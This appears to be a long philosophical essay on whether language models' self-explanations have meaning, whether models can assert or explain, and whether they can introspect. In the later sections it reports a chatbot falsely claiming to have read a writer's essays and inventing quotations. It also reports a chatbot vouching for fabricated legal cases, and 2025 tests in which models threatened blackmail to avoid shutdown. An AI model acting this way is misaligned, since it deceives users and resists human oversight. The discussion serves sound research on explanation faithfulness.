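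Singular and plural are still features of language, not of objects such as cabinets. Millière and Buckner explain that, on most theories, an internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, affects what the system does, and has the function of tracking that thing. Without that function, the state could never be mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models can acquire such functions in the later stages of training, when people reward true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage should determine whether a model's words have meaning, given how capable models were before it. This objection is somewhat weaker for reasoning models, whose abilities depend much more on later training. But raters often reward what they find convincing, so if training gives the words of a self-explanation a function, it may not be the function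 of reporting what determined the answer.

### Meaning from other people's words

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think the worry about grounding rests on a mistaken picture of how words come to refer to things. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he makes a false statement about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants traced the same words in the sand, the words would not refer to anyone.

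Luke differs from the ants because he got Peano's name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. He can refer to Peano without knowing anything about him. Here Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word's history can fix what it refers to. Ordinary speakers also defer to experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech. A model's training text is full of words with such histories, so "ST segment" in a model's output might refer to part of a heart trace, just as it does when a patient repeats the phrase to his wife.

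Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers whose words have that history, and they leave open whether membership requires an intention. Kripke thought that passing on a name requires one. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark, their use of it doesn't refer to the emperor, because they don't intend to use it as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that any such intention must be simple enough for a young child to have, and that nobody should demand more of models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to talk as others do isn't enough, because it doesn't determine which of the two kinds of bat a speaker means.

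Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a text screen as his only contact with the world. He gradually learns to write messages, and most people would probably agree that his words refer to things outside the chamber. But one of his messages is "Get me out of here!", which is hard to read without picturing someone who wants to get out. The example is good evidence that words can refer even if the speaker has never seen or touched what they refer to, but much weaker evidence that they can refer if the speaker has no mind.

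Other philosophers don't require the intention. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, since engineers build models to continue past usage, while Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough. Lederman and Mahowald hold that outputs derive their meaning from the human text in the training data, somewhat as a photocopy does from its original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because the copier preserves what she wrote. A self-explanation is not such a copy, because nobody has written about this model's answer to this patient. Any meaning it has must come from the established meanings of its words and the grammar that combines them.

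Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, a model trained on English\* would have the same parameters as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics but not to meaning. Someone who thinks history determines what a word refers to can accept this. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, people there have the same beliefs about their "water" as people here, yet the word refers to a different liquid. On this view, two identical models could likewise produce the same sentence with different meanings.

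Grindrod argues that philosophers should stop asking whether models meet the conditions for having meaningful mental states and ask what it takes to use a public language. Using a public language is easier, because the language already exists. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal directly with the thing named and can add to what people know about it, from the consumers, who rely on the producers' information. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are only ever consumers. Like most patients, they depend on cardiologists who read heart traces to keep the phrase "ST segment" connected to hearts.

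Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, a requirement Grindrod leaves out. Ruth Millikan's theory needs no such adjustment. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and that each new use inherits this function whatever the speaker is thinking. Grindrod argues that models' uses inherit it too, because training makes models sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word. A word can have a function without performing it every time. People presumably keep using "because" partly since it helps hearers learn what caused what, and the word would still have that function in an explanation that got the cause wrong.

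Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think philosophers built these theories too closely around human speakers and should revise them before applying them to machines. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book, a name in a system's output can refer to the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training, and the system needs no intention for this to happen. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the dominant source, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule based only on the training text, but a rule could also take account of the conversation. By 2025 Cappelen and Dever were calling ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs and desires of its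 own. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be.

### Meaning without intention

Stone and Stojnić describe a puzzle: chatbots' sentences seem meaningful, meaning seems to require communicative intentions, and chatbots seem to have none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the sentences are meaningless, while Cappelen and Dever conclude that chatbots have intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, even when people are talking, and they think the existing evidence about human language is enough to resolve the puzzle.

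Slips of the tongue are among Stone and Stojnić's best evidence. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. The answer is false and the contestant loses the point, despite not meaning to say anything about rats. In psychologists' models of speech, related words compete for selection, and sometimes the wrong one is selected. Stone and Stojnić argue that the speaker has still used the selected word, with its ordinary meaning. Language models also learn words from people and select among them, so their words have ordinary meanings too, unlike marks left by ants or waves.

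Sita's bat fits both this account and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, because she selected the word she intended. In the quiz, the intended and selected words differ, and the selected word determines what the contestant said, which favours Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant at least has a concept of rats, and a model does not. But Luke's concept of Peano was almost empty, and what little it contained was wrong. On balance, the case for giving ordinary words in a model's output their ordinary meanings seems stronger.

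Pronouns are harder, because their reference changes with every use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. They argue that if a model produced these sentences, nothing would settle who was wearing whose glasses. Stone and Stojnić hold that rules of language rank the people in a text by prominence, and that a pronoun refers to the most prominent one who fits. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though the speaker obviously meant Thatcher.

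So grammar can override an obvious intention. But it may not always determine the meaning, and the sentences about the glasses still seem to have several good readings. Grindrod, who also thinks models use words meaningfully, acknowledges that explaining expressions such as "that" needs much more work. The usual alternatives to intention include pointing, intonation and what the speakers can see, and models have little or no access to these.

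### "I said yes because of the patient's age"

In a complete self-explanation such as "I said yes because of the patient's age", the word "age" is the easiest to interpret. It can also mean a period of history, but the conversation already contains a description of a patient that gives his age. On all of these positions, the word would refer to how long he has lived. Mandelkern and Linzen, and Grindrod, would say this is because English speakers have long used it that way. Stone and Stojnić would add that the model selected this sense of the word, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the reader did.

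The word "I" is less straightforward. When a person uses it, nobody has to ask which part of the person it refers to. When a model uses it, it could refer to the trained model, which may be running in thousands of other conversations, or only to the model's activity in this one. It could also refer to the product, whose maker might switch models between the answer and the explanation. In that case, "I said yes" would be true of the product but not of the model producing the explanation. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, models made choices in some conversations and in others reported the weights behind those choices, so "I" in those reports would have to refer to something that lasts beyond a single conversation. Rules that rank the people in a text don't help much, because "I" refers to whoever produces the text.

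The patient's question doesn't depend on this. An evaluator can instead test the sentence "The answer was yes because of the patient's age," which leaves out who answered but keeps the claim the patient cares about.

The most important word in an explanation is "because". It doesn't name an object, so it may seem to need no grounding. According to conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from the part it plays in reasoning, so anyone who uses "and" according to the right rules means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, switching on only when both its inputs are on, without meaning anything. The pattern amounts to "and" only if it connects things that already have a meaning. If they are right, "because" has a meaning in a model's output only if the words around it do too.

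Even then, it may be unclear what the "because" explains. Stone and Stojnić treat the connections between sentences as part of what a text means. Their example is "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there." Readers understand that his family explains the trip, though neither sentence states this. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", they look for an explanation and can't find one. In the same way, readers recognise "because of his age" as an explanation when it answers a bare "why?", but the "why?" could be any of several questions. If a doctor had given the reply, the patient could ask which question she was answering. If a model has no intentions, or if its intentions don't affect what its words mean, there may be no fact about which question the reply answered.

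The full sentence is clearer, since "I said yes because" makes the answer itself the thing to explain. Users can reduce the ambiguity further by asking something more specific, such as whether the answer would have changed if the man had been younger.

### Whether a false explanation must mean something

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were best, it replied that it would read them as an editor would. She sent a link to an essay, and it called the essay "stunning" without having retrieved the text. When she later became suspicious, it insisted that it had read every word and quoted lines about Madonna and Instagram that she had never written. It eventually explained that it hadn't mentioned those subjects earlier "because I never saw them".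 It blamed restrictions on one website and implied that it had been able to read her pieces on another, though it had not read those either.

Stone and Stojnić use this conversation to argue that critics of chatbots rely on the meaning of what chatbots output. Researchers call invented quotations and facts hallucinations. If ChatGPT hallucinated the lines it attributed to Guinzburg, then its sentences made a false claim about her, which they could not have done without having content. The reply about reading like an editor was misleading because its words had their ordinary meaning, which described something ChatGPT was not doing.

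Calling a self-explanation unfaithful seems to be the same kind of criticism. When a model explains its answer with "because of his age" and a researcher tests this by changing the age, the researcher is treating the explanation as a claim that age made a difference to the answer.

A sceptic can agree and add that the researcher supplied the claim. Bender and three colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper, described the coherence of the models' output as an illusion in the reader's mind. A critic could likewise say that ChatGPT's text gave Guinzburg false beliefs, without accepting that the text itself was false. Stone and Stojnić find such rewordings cumbersome, but a cumbersome description can still be correct. Their better argument is that the same reasoning would make human sentences meaningless whenever the right intention was missing. The doctor's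 misdirected text, for example, would only have seemed to mean something to the nurse, which is a strange conclusion.

Heatmaps suggest a compromise. Sevastjanova and El-Assady judge them by whether they represent the model accurately, although a heatmap contains no sentences and intends nothing. It only needs a rule for reading it, for example that darker colours mark more important words. An explanation must therefore have some content to be unfaithful, but the model needn't intend that content. For a self-explanation, the rule is ordinary English, which no single reader can change at will. Researchers on either side of the dispute can use that rule to test whether the explanation is accurate.

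They may still disagree about ambiguous cases. Hattiangadi and Schoubye advise readers to choose the interpretation of an output that is likely to teach them most, so "bat" should be read as the animal. This is sensible for someone learning about mammals, but it would be a poor way to judge self-explanations. "Because of his age" can be medically sound even when it is not why the model gave its answer. A reader who always prefers the more useful interpretation will therefore rarely find a self-explanation unfaithful, and will fall into the trap Sevastjanova and El-Assady describe. Researchers need to decide what an explanation means before they test it, and keep to that interpretation when they see the results.

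## Whether a model can perform the act of explaining

A sentence can have a meaning even if nobody asserts it. In an example from *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), someone tests a microphone by saying that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad. The sentence is clear and true, but the speaker hasn't told anyone anything about Chad. Likewise, an actor playing a doctor can say "because of your age" when there is no diagnosis to explain. So even if the words of a model's self-explanation refer to a real patient's age, perhaps nobody has explained anything to the patient. Arguments about reference don't settle this. Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer successfully and still produce a false claim, which raises the question of who, if anyone, is committed to it.

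### What Grice asked of a speaker

In a 1957 paper called "Meaning", Grice set out what it takes for a person to mean something by an utterance. Applied to assertion, his account requires three intentions:

1. The speaker intends to produce a belief in the hearer.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for forming the belief.

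A doctor who says "because of your age" to a patient normally has all of these. She wants him to believe that his age led her to the diagnosis and to see that she is trying to tell him so. She also expects him to believe it partly because she is telling him, since he can't inspect her reasoning.

Suppose the doctor instead hands a colleague two files that differ only in the patient's age and the diagnosis. The colleague will probably conclude that age made the difference, but he would have concluded the same if he had found the files by chance. Unlike the patient, he bases his belief on the files and not on the doctor's word.

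Like the patient, a user who reads a model's self-explanation usually has to take the explainer's word for it. If the model has no intentions, it can't vouch for the explanation. The text could still be good evidence, as the files are, but only if it is reliably connected to what determined the answer.

### The case against models as explainers

Sceptics can turn Grice's account into a short argument:

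1. Explaining something to someone is a communicative act.
2. Communicative acts require communicative intent.
3. Models have no communicative intent.
4. So models do not explain anything to anyone.

(A person can accept all of this and still hold that the model's sentence has a literal meaning, which is a separate dispute.)

The opening premise is true of explaining something to someone, but one thing can also explain another without telling anyone anything, as a blocked artery explains a patient's chest pain. If the argument works, it shows that the model is not an explainer, but the user may still have an explanation. That explanation would be incomplete as an answer to "why did you say yes?", which is a request for someone to account for what they did.

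Grice's conditions may also be too strict. Williams and Bayne note that adults in ordinary conversation often rely on crude shortcuts instead of reasoning about what the other person will recognise. Other theories of assertion don't require these intentions. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* discusses an influential one, on which to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. The doctor does this even if she never considers her patient's state of mind. But a model does not obviously make assertions on this theory either, since a commitment seems to require someone whom other people can hold to it.

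### Function and sanction

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) treats assertion as a social practice with norms and gives two requirements for taking part. An entity's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

Base models, trained only to predict text, do not meet the requirement that outputs have a descriptive function. Their outputs are supposed to be likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Developers often fine-tune models to make their outputs correct or keep them close to a source. Butlin and Viebahn accept that models fine-tuned in this way may produce outputs with descriptive functions, but argue that nobody can sanction these models.

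Butlin and Viebahn think sanctioning requires that listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn hold that nothing is good or bad for current models, because they have no interests. They compare these models to a thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but hardly anyone would say it asserts that the room is warm.

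The requirement about interests may exclude small children. Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for a toddler in any robust sense, yet a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems to be doing something close to asserting. The requirement also makes whether models can assert depend on whether they have interests, which is at least as hard to settle.

The requirement about function is more useful for judging self-explanations, because it applies to each kind of output separately. Rewarding a model for correct medical answers may give "he probably has heart disease" the function of describing the patient, but it doesn't give "I said yes because of his age" the function of describing the model. So a fine-tuned model could meet the requirement when it outputs a diagnosis but fail it when it outputs the reason. Rewarding accurate self-reports might give those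 reports the function of describing the model. The closest example so far is Plunkett and colleagues' further training, which taught models to report the weights behind their choices.

### The argument from theory of mind

A theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states, and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that models can't have intentions about mental states, the kind Grice's conditions require. He takes no position on whether models can have intentions at all.

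Tiehen starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from data about correlations alone. Church records from Murcia, Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, illustrate the problem. Rain was 71 per cent more likely on days within a month of the church's prayers for it. The economists who studied the records think drought led people to pray and also tended to precede rain, but the correlation would also fit prayer causing rain. A system that learned only the correlation could not tell which explanation was right.

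According to Pearl, standard language models are in this position because they start without causal assumptions and learn which words tend to follow which. Tiehen adds that a theory of mind is a causal theory, which includes claims such as "beliefs and desires together cause actions". A system that doesn't understand causes therefore has no concept of belief, so it can't intend to cause a belief in a hearer or intend the hearer to recognise an intention. On this view, a chatbot can't pray, even if it outputs "Please God, make it rain" at exactly the right moments.

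If the argument is sound, there are two reasons to doubt that a model can explain itself. The model could not intend the user to believe anything, and it would not understand the causal "because" in its own output.

The argument is weakest where it applies Pearl's claim to language models. A model's training text contains much more than a table of prayers and rainy days, including people's conclusions about causes, reports of the experiments that led to them and, quite possibly, the economists' own account of Murcia. Pearl claims that causal conclusions need causal assumptions from somewhere, and it isn't clear why a model couldn't take them from text, as people take most of theirs from other people. Many models also now run programs and receive the results, so they can intervene as well as observe. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic than Pearl, and argues mainly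 about what would follow if Pearl were right.

Tiehen also has to account for models' success on tests of theory of mind. In one, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look where she had left it. On questions that nest six mental states (I know that you believe that I want, and so on), it scored 93 per cent and human adults scored 82 per cent. Tiehen replies that a child has to infer other people's mental states, which are hidden, whereas the words "believe" and "want" appear in the text a model is given. A model could learn how such words are used together without having any theory of what they stand for.

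Tiehen thinks behaviour outside the tests would be better evidence. A model with a theory of mind should use it to get what it wants, so models that regularly lied or threatened blackmail to pursue their goals would count strongly against his view. He judged the evidence for this underwhelming, though he mentions experiments from 2024 that, taken at face value, show models trying to deceive people. The evidence is stronger now. In tests that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several companies threatened to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. These threats were made for a purpose, which is what Tiehen asked for, though a sceptic can say that the models were following a familiar plot. The threats make it much harder to be confident that models cannot aim to affect someone's mind.

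### Detecting an intention and having one

Looking inside a model might settle the matter more directly. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models represent what a user is trying to do by sending a message. In the tests, a user shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions of the message end in the same words, and only an earlier clause shows which the user wants. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier of a model's activations, to tell the two apart. It did so almost perfectly in all six models tested, even for phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier that used only the words of the message did no better than chance. When the model had to infer an unstated wish from context, the probe was still right 87 to 95 per cent of the time.

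This is some evidence against Tiehen, because the activations carry information about what a person wants, not just the words they used. But it isn't evidence of communicative intent, because Kwon's probe detects the user's intention, while Grice's conditions concern the speaker's. A mail filter that separates complaints from compliments also has to detect what the senders were doing, but we don't take that as evidence that the filter wants to complain.

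Kwon also found that in three of the six models, information about the sender's wish was present but often did not affect the reply. One small model offered feedback to about a third of the people who only wanted recognition. When Kwon added a suitable pattern of numbers to its activations, the share of replies that respected the wish rose from 65 to 98 per cent. To find an intention of the model's own, researchers would need to identify a state that represents an effect on the hearer and leads the model to choose words because they are likely to produce that effect.

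Williams and Bayne cite work that comes somewhat closer. Todd and colleagues found compact internal states, called function vectors, that correspond to tasks such as translating a text or giving the opposite of a word. Adding one of these states makes the model start the task, and disrupting it makes the model stop, so the states guide action a little as intentions do. But giving the opposite of a word isn't about anybody's mind, so a model could have many such states without meeting any of Grice's conditions.

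### Positions in between

Williams and Bayne think both sides wrongly assume that the question has a yes-or-no answer. A child who takes a few hesitant steps is neither a walker nor a non-walker. Similarly, the toddler who says "zoo!" has only a partial grasp of words, other minds and the norms of conversation. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, and argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mixture of abilities. Chatbots can defend and retract claims far better than a toddler can, and some, unlike the self-calibrating thermometer, have internal states that behave a little like beliefs. For example, Marks and Tegmark found a direction in two models' activations that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activations along it made the models treat false statements as true.

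Other philosophers object that one can't half promise or half assert. That seems wrong about children, who learn to assert gradually. But treating a model's self-explanation as a proto-assertion raises a practical difficulty. People make allowances for toddlers and don't rely on what they say when making medical decisions. A user given a proto-assertion still has to find out which features of an assertion it lacks, and most importantly whether the stated reason has any reliable connection to the cause of the model's output.

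Millière and Buckner likewise leave room for limited analogues of communicative intent in models. Marsili also takes a middle position in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, arguing that models' outputs satisfy several rival definitions of assertion to different degrees. This would explain why people have conflicting intuitions about whether models make assertions. A self-explanation can count as an assertion if asserting means presenting something as true, but may not if it means taking responsibility for what is said.

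*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless and that users engage in make-believe when they treat these outputs as speech. This needn't involve delusion. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that played a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum took such reactions for delusion, but Mallory thinks the secretary could have imagined a therapist while knowing there wasn't one.

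Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. When someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, listeners imagine a boot and learn where the town is. This idea does not depend on the claim that the words are meaningless. The words could have their ordinary meaning, and the make-believe would be that somebody is asserting them. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. A more pressing worry for self-explanations is that the make-believe may not match the facts. The boot is informative because Italy really is that shape. Imagining that the model weighed the patient's age and is now reporting it will teach the user something about the model only if the text matches what happened inside it.

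### A refusal with a reason

Suppose an insurer uses a language model both to assess applications for travel cover and to chat with applicants. It turns down the older of the two heart patients. He asks why, and the reply is "We cannot offer you cover because of your age." No employee has seen the application or the reply.

The word "we" suggests that the insurer is speaking through the chatbot. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she asks for. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the system issues.

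Williams and Bayne, drawing on Butlin and Viebahn, object that there are two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script only passes on another person's assertion, while a spokesperson with more freedom makes their own assertions about what their employer thinks, and needs the usual mental abilities to do so. If the insurer has a rule against covering men of this age and the chatbot relays it, then the chatbot is like the script-reader and the insurer has explained the refusal. But if the model arrived at the refusal without a rule and then generated a reason for it, nobody at the insurer had that reason in mind, so the model had no explanation to pass on. We could treat the model as a spokesperson only by assuming it has the mental abilities in dispute. By Grice's conditions, then, it seems that nobody has explained the refusal to this man.

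Someone may still be held responsible for the reply. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a passenger who booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had indicated that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline refused the refund because it didn't allow claims after travel, and it argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's reply. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or a static page, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

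The tribunal reached this result without asking whether the chatbot could assert anything. It only had to find that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless about it, and that the passenger had reasonably relied on it and lost money. So a company can be liable for words that nobody meant. The decision is a limited guide to the insurance case because it doesn't record whether the chatbot used a language model, and it concerned wrong advice about a refund, not a false reason for a refusal. By the same reasoning, the heart patient would have to show how the false reason harmed him, for example that he thought only his age had counted and so never had the flat ST segment on his heart trace rechecked.

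Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a company's liability doesn't cover everything a speaker owes a listener. People who assert something owe it to the particular person they are talking to that it is true and that they have a good reason for saying it. Löhr imagines a future home assistant that learns from its owner and fails to place an order it had promised to place. The maker can check whether the product is defective but may not be able to find out why this order failed, and an apology from the maker for that one broken promise would seem out of place. Löhr would rather extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots than conclude that they don't speak at all.

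The gap is real, but it also occurs with people. A bank may have to answer for what a clerk told a customer years ago, even though the clerk has left and nobody knows what he was thinking. Calling a chatbot responsible would not get the customer an explanation unless the chatbot could find out why it produced the original output. The insurer can at least run the application again with a different age to see whether the result changes.

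### Which standards need a speaker

An explanation can be true or false without a speaker, just as a clock can be wrong without having an opinion about the time. When an insurer has refused a man's application, the explanation "because of your age" is false if his age made no difference. Relevance doesn't need a speaker either, because anyone can check whether the text bears on the question. If the applicant asked what determined the insurer's decision, a reply about arteries is irrelevant, whoever or whatever produced it.

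Readers have less right to assume that a relevant reply includes everything decisive, since that inference depends on a cooperative speaker. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that such cooperation requires respect for the hearer, meaning a disposition to take the hearer's goal into account and act accordingly. On this view, respect within a shared activity calls for respect in return. People owe current models none, so Almotahari concludes that the models can't be showing any. The argument relies heavily on the assumption that people owe models no respect. Still, the applicant can conclude nothing from a model not mentioning the ST segment unless someone has checked that the model's self-explanations usually mention whatever mattered.

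An airport computer can tell passengers about a gate change as well as an employee using the same loudspeaker, because the airport has connected the computer's announcements to its schedule. A defender of chatbots can point to this example, but it is in doubt whether a model's explanations of its own behavior are similarly connected to what caused that behavior.

Sincerity does need a speaker, or at least something with beliefs. If the model believes nothing about why it refused, its reply is neither honest nor a lie. Strictly, it isn't a confabulation either, since confabulation is sincere. Williams and Bayne's position would allow a weaker standard. If a model has an internal state that tracks what determined its answer, researchers could check whether the self-explanation agrees with that state, and a mismatch would be something like insincerity. But the truth-tracking states that Marks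 and Tegmark found concerned statements in the input, not the causes of the model's own answers.

Answerability requires someone who can defend a reason or withdraw it, and the defence or withdrawal has to mean something. A chatbot can easily produce either. But Wu found that, under pressure, most models abandoned choices they had actually made, so a retraction alone is poor evidence that the reason was wrong. The refused applicant will learn little by arguing with the chatbot. He should complain to the insurer, which can test the reason and which a tribunal can hold to its answer.

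## Whether a model can know why it answered

A model's explanation of its own answer can be reliable only if something connects the explanation to whatever determined the answer. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that there is no such connection.

### The argument for "exoplanations"

Sarkar's argument starts from how the software produces an explanation:

1. To explain an answer, the software runs the model again and gets a new series of predicted tokens.
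2. A real explanation of how the model produced the answer would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, parameters or activations involved.
3. The new run has no access to those facts.
4. So the new text cannot reflect them.

Sarkar calls the reason a model gives for its answer an exoplanation, because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. Sarkar thinks even "rationalisation" is too generous a term, since it implies some reflection on the original process. The same is true when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the reason. The request for a reason may improve the answer, and the answer will shape the reason, but the reason is still not based on how the model computed the answer.

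The danger is that people mistake exoplanations for reports. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. To check one, they had asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases included it.

Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still be useful. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model usually needs to know what the formula does, not how the model found it. Arguments for and against an answer can also help a reader judge it. Sarkar would let chatbots offer such material to justify an answer, with a warning that it doesn't explain what caused their behaviour.

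The second step requires more than the heart patient needs, since he only wants to know whether a younger man would have got a different answer. A reply could be right about this by luck, or because age matters in most heart cases. The patient needs it to be right because of some connection to what happened in the model, so that he could also rely on it in a less typical case. Whether such a connection is possible depends on the third step, which Sarkar assumes rather than proves.

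### What remains of the earlier run

Generating an explanation is indeed another run, but within one conversation the model does not start from nothing. At each position, every layer turns the activation into a query, a key and a value, which are further lists of numbers. *Vegas* (2026), a paper on generating text faster, gives the standard formula for combining them:

output = softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

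Here *q* is the query at the current position, *K* and *V* contain the keys and values of all positions so far, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. The layer scores each position by how well its key matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. With two positions that score 2 and 0, the first gets about 88 per cent of the weight. Each layer uses this operation, called attention, to mix in information from earlier positions.

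The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) explains that this is safe because text added later never changes the internal states at earlier positions. So when the patient asks why, the keys and values that the model computed while processing his age are still in the cache, unchanged, and each layer can read the ones it produced earlier. Sarkar's third step is therefore false as a general claim about a single conversation.

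Stored states can also carry information that the visible text lacks. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a model that summarises each block of its reasoning. The software then hides the block and keeps the summary. The model computed the summary's stored keys and values while it could still read the block. When the researchers recomputed them without the block, the model's score on 30 competition maths problems fell from 66.1 to 50.8 per cent, although the text of the summaries had not changed.

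In a new conversation the old keys and values are normally gone, and only the weights and whatever text the user supplies remain. If the patient types only that the model said yes and asks why, nothing in the input records his ST segment. If he pastes in the whole earlier text and the model is the same, the software will compute the same keys and values again, apart from small rounding differences, because the text and the weights determine them. The cache therefore gives the model no extra record in an ordinary conversation. Its advantage over an outside reader is that its weights turn the text into the same internal states that led to the answer. (Even these do not record the random draw, if the software picked "yes" when "no" was almost as probable.)

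Access to those states still doesn't guarantee that the explanation uses them, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that reading more explanations won't show whether it does. Suppose a change to the input is known to alter the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it. The computation behind the explanation may not have used that factor, or it may have used the factor without naming it. The text would look the same either way, so researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell which happened.

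### What would count as access

A system has privileged access to its own states if it has information about them that an outside observer with the same inputs lacks. If the model reports that age affected its answer, and a cardiologist who read the same description would have guessed this, the report is not evidence of privileged access, even if it is true.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness:

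- **Accuracy.** The model's description of its internal state is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that outputs "I am a transformer" because its training text included the phrase is accurate but fails this condition.
- **Internality.** The dependence does not run through text the model has already output. Otherwise the model could simply read its own words, as anyone else could.
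- **Metacognitive representation.** The model has registered something about its own state before describing it, and isn't just putting the state into words.

The last condition requires a second-order representation, meaning a representation about another representation. An activation that represents the patient's age is first-order because it is about the patient. A representation that marks the age as having decided the answer would be second-order. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access alone doesn't establish introspection in this strong sense. Every task a model performs uses its internal states, including classifying a film review as positive, which nobody would call introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. The rule could be right every time without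 representing anything about itself.

The patient needs the model's explanation to be accurate and grounded. Internality matters less to him, but researchers need it to rule out that the model merely reread its own output. The patient can do without a second-order representation, much as a driver can rely on a fuel gauge that has no awareness of measuring fuel.

### Planting a thought

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check when nobody knows what the state contains. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, got around this by inserting known content himself. He recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern of numbers for that word's concept. He added this pattern to the model's activations while it responded to a prompt explaining that a researcher might be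 injecting thoughts.

Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the company's released models never reported one. The successful reports came before the output had mentioned the concept, so the model could not have inferred it from its own text. Injections also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the output contained a denial of any injected thought, followed by a statement that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

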